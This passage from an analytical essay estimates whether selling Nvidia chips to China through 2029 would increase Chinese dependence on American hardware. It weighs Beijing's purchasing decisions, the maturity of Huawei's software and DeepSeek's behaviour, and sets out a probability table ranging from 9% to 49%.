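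This explains DeepSeek's behavior better than the controls' supporters usually admit. If Chinese companies alone made the decision, it might justify more than 50% confidence in the claim. But Shan and Patel also mention pressure inside and outside DeepSeek to build a fully Chinese system, and that pressure would continue even if Nvidia's chips were on sale. They consider Huawei's software mature, while Epoch finds it far behind Nvidia's. If Epoch is right, there is more dependence on Nvidia left to preserve, but the controls would also take longer to end it.

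### The verdict on dependence

The claim holds only if Beijing lets companies buy on a large scale through 2029 and the purchases change what those companies use. After the H200 episode, a 35% chance that Beijing allows this seems fair. If it does, the purchases are likely to have a large effect, with a probability of perhaps 70%, because Huawei's output is small. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 25%, down from 45%.

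| Reading | Beijing allows large purchases | They raise the American share by 25 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Central | 35% | 70% | 25% |
| Generous | 70% | 70% | 49% |

Nearly all the difference comes from the first column, and the evidence on Beijing's intentions covers less than a year of decisions about one aging chip. Someone with good information about what Chinese officials would do if offered Blackwell could reasonably choose an estimate near the top or the bottom of the range. A shorter deadline would help the chipmakers' case, because Huawei's memory shortage is worst now. Limiting the claim to training would also help it.

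Whether the American share is a good measure of dependence is a separate judgement. A larger share gives Washington influence only if losing the next shipment would hurt China, and chips already delivered keep working for years. China could buy three million H200s, become more dependent by this measure, and still withstand a cutoff better than it could today. A reader who cares mainly about Nvidia's hold on Chinese programmers may think the sales worthwhile at 25%, while one who cares about how much computing power China has could oppose them even at 49%.
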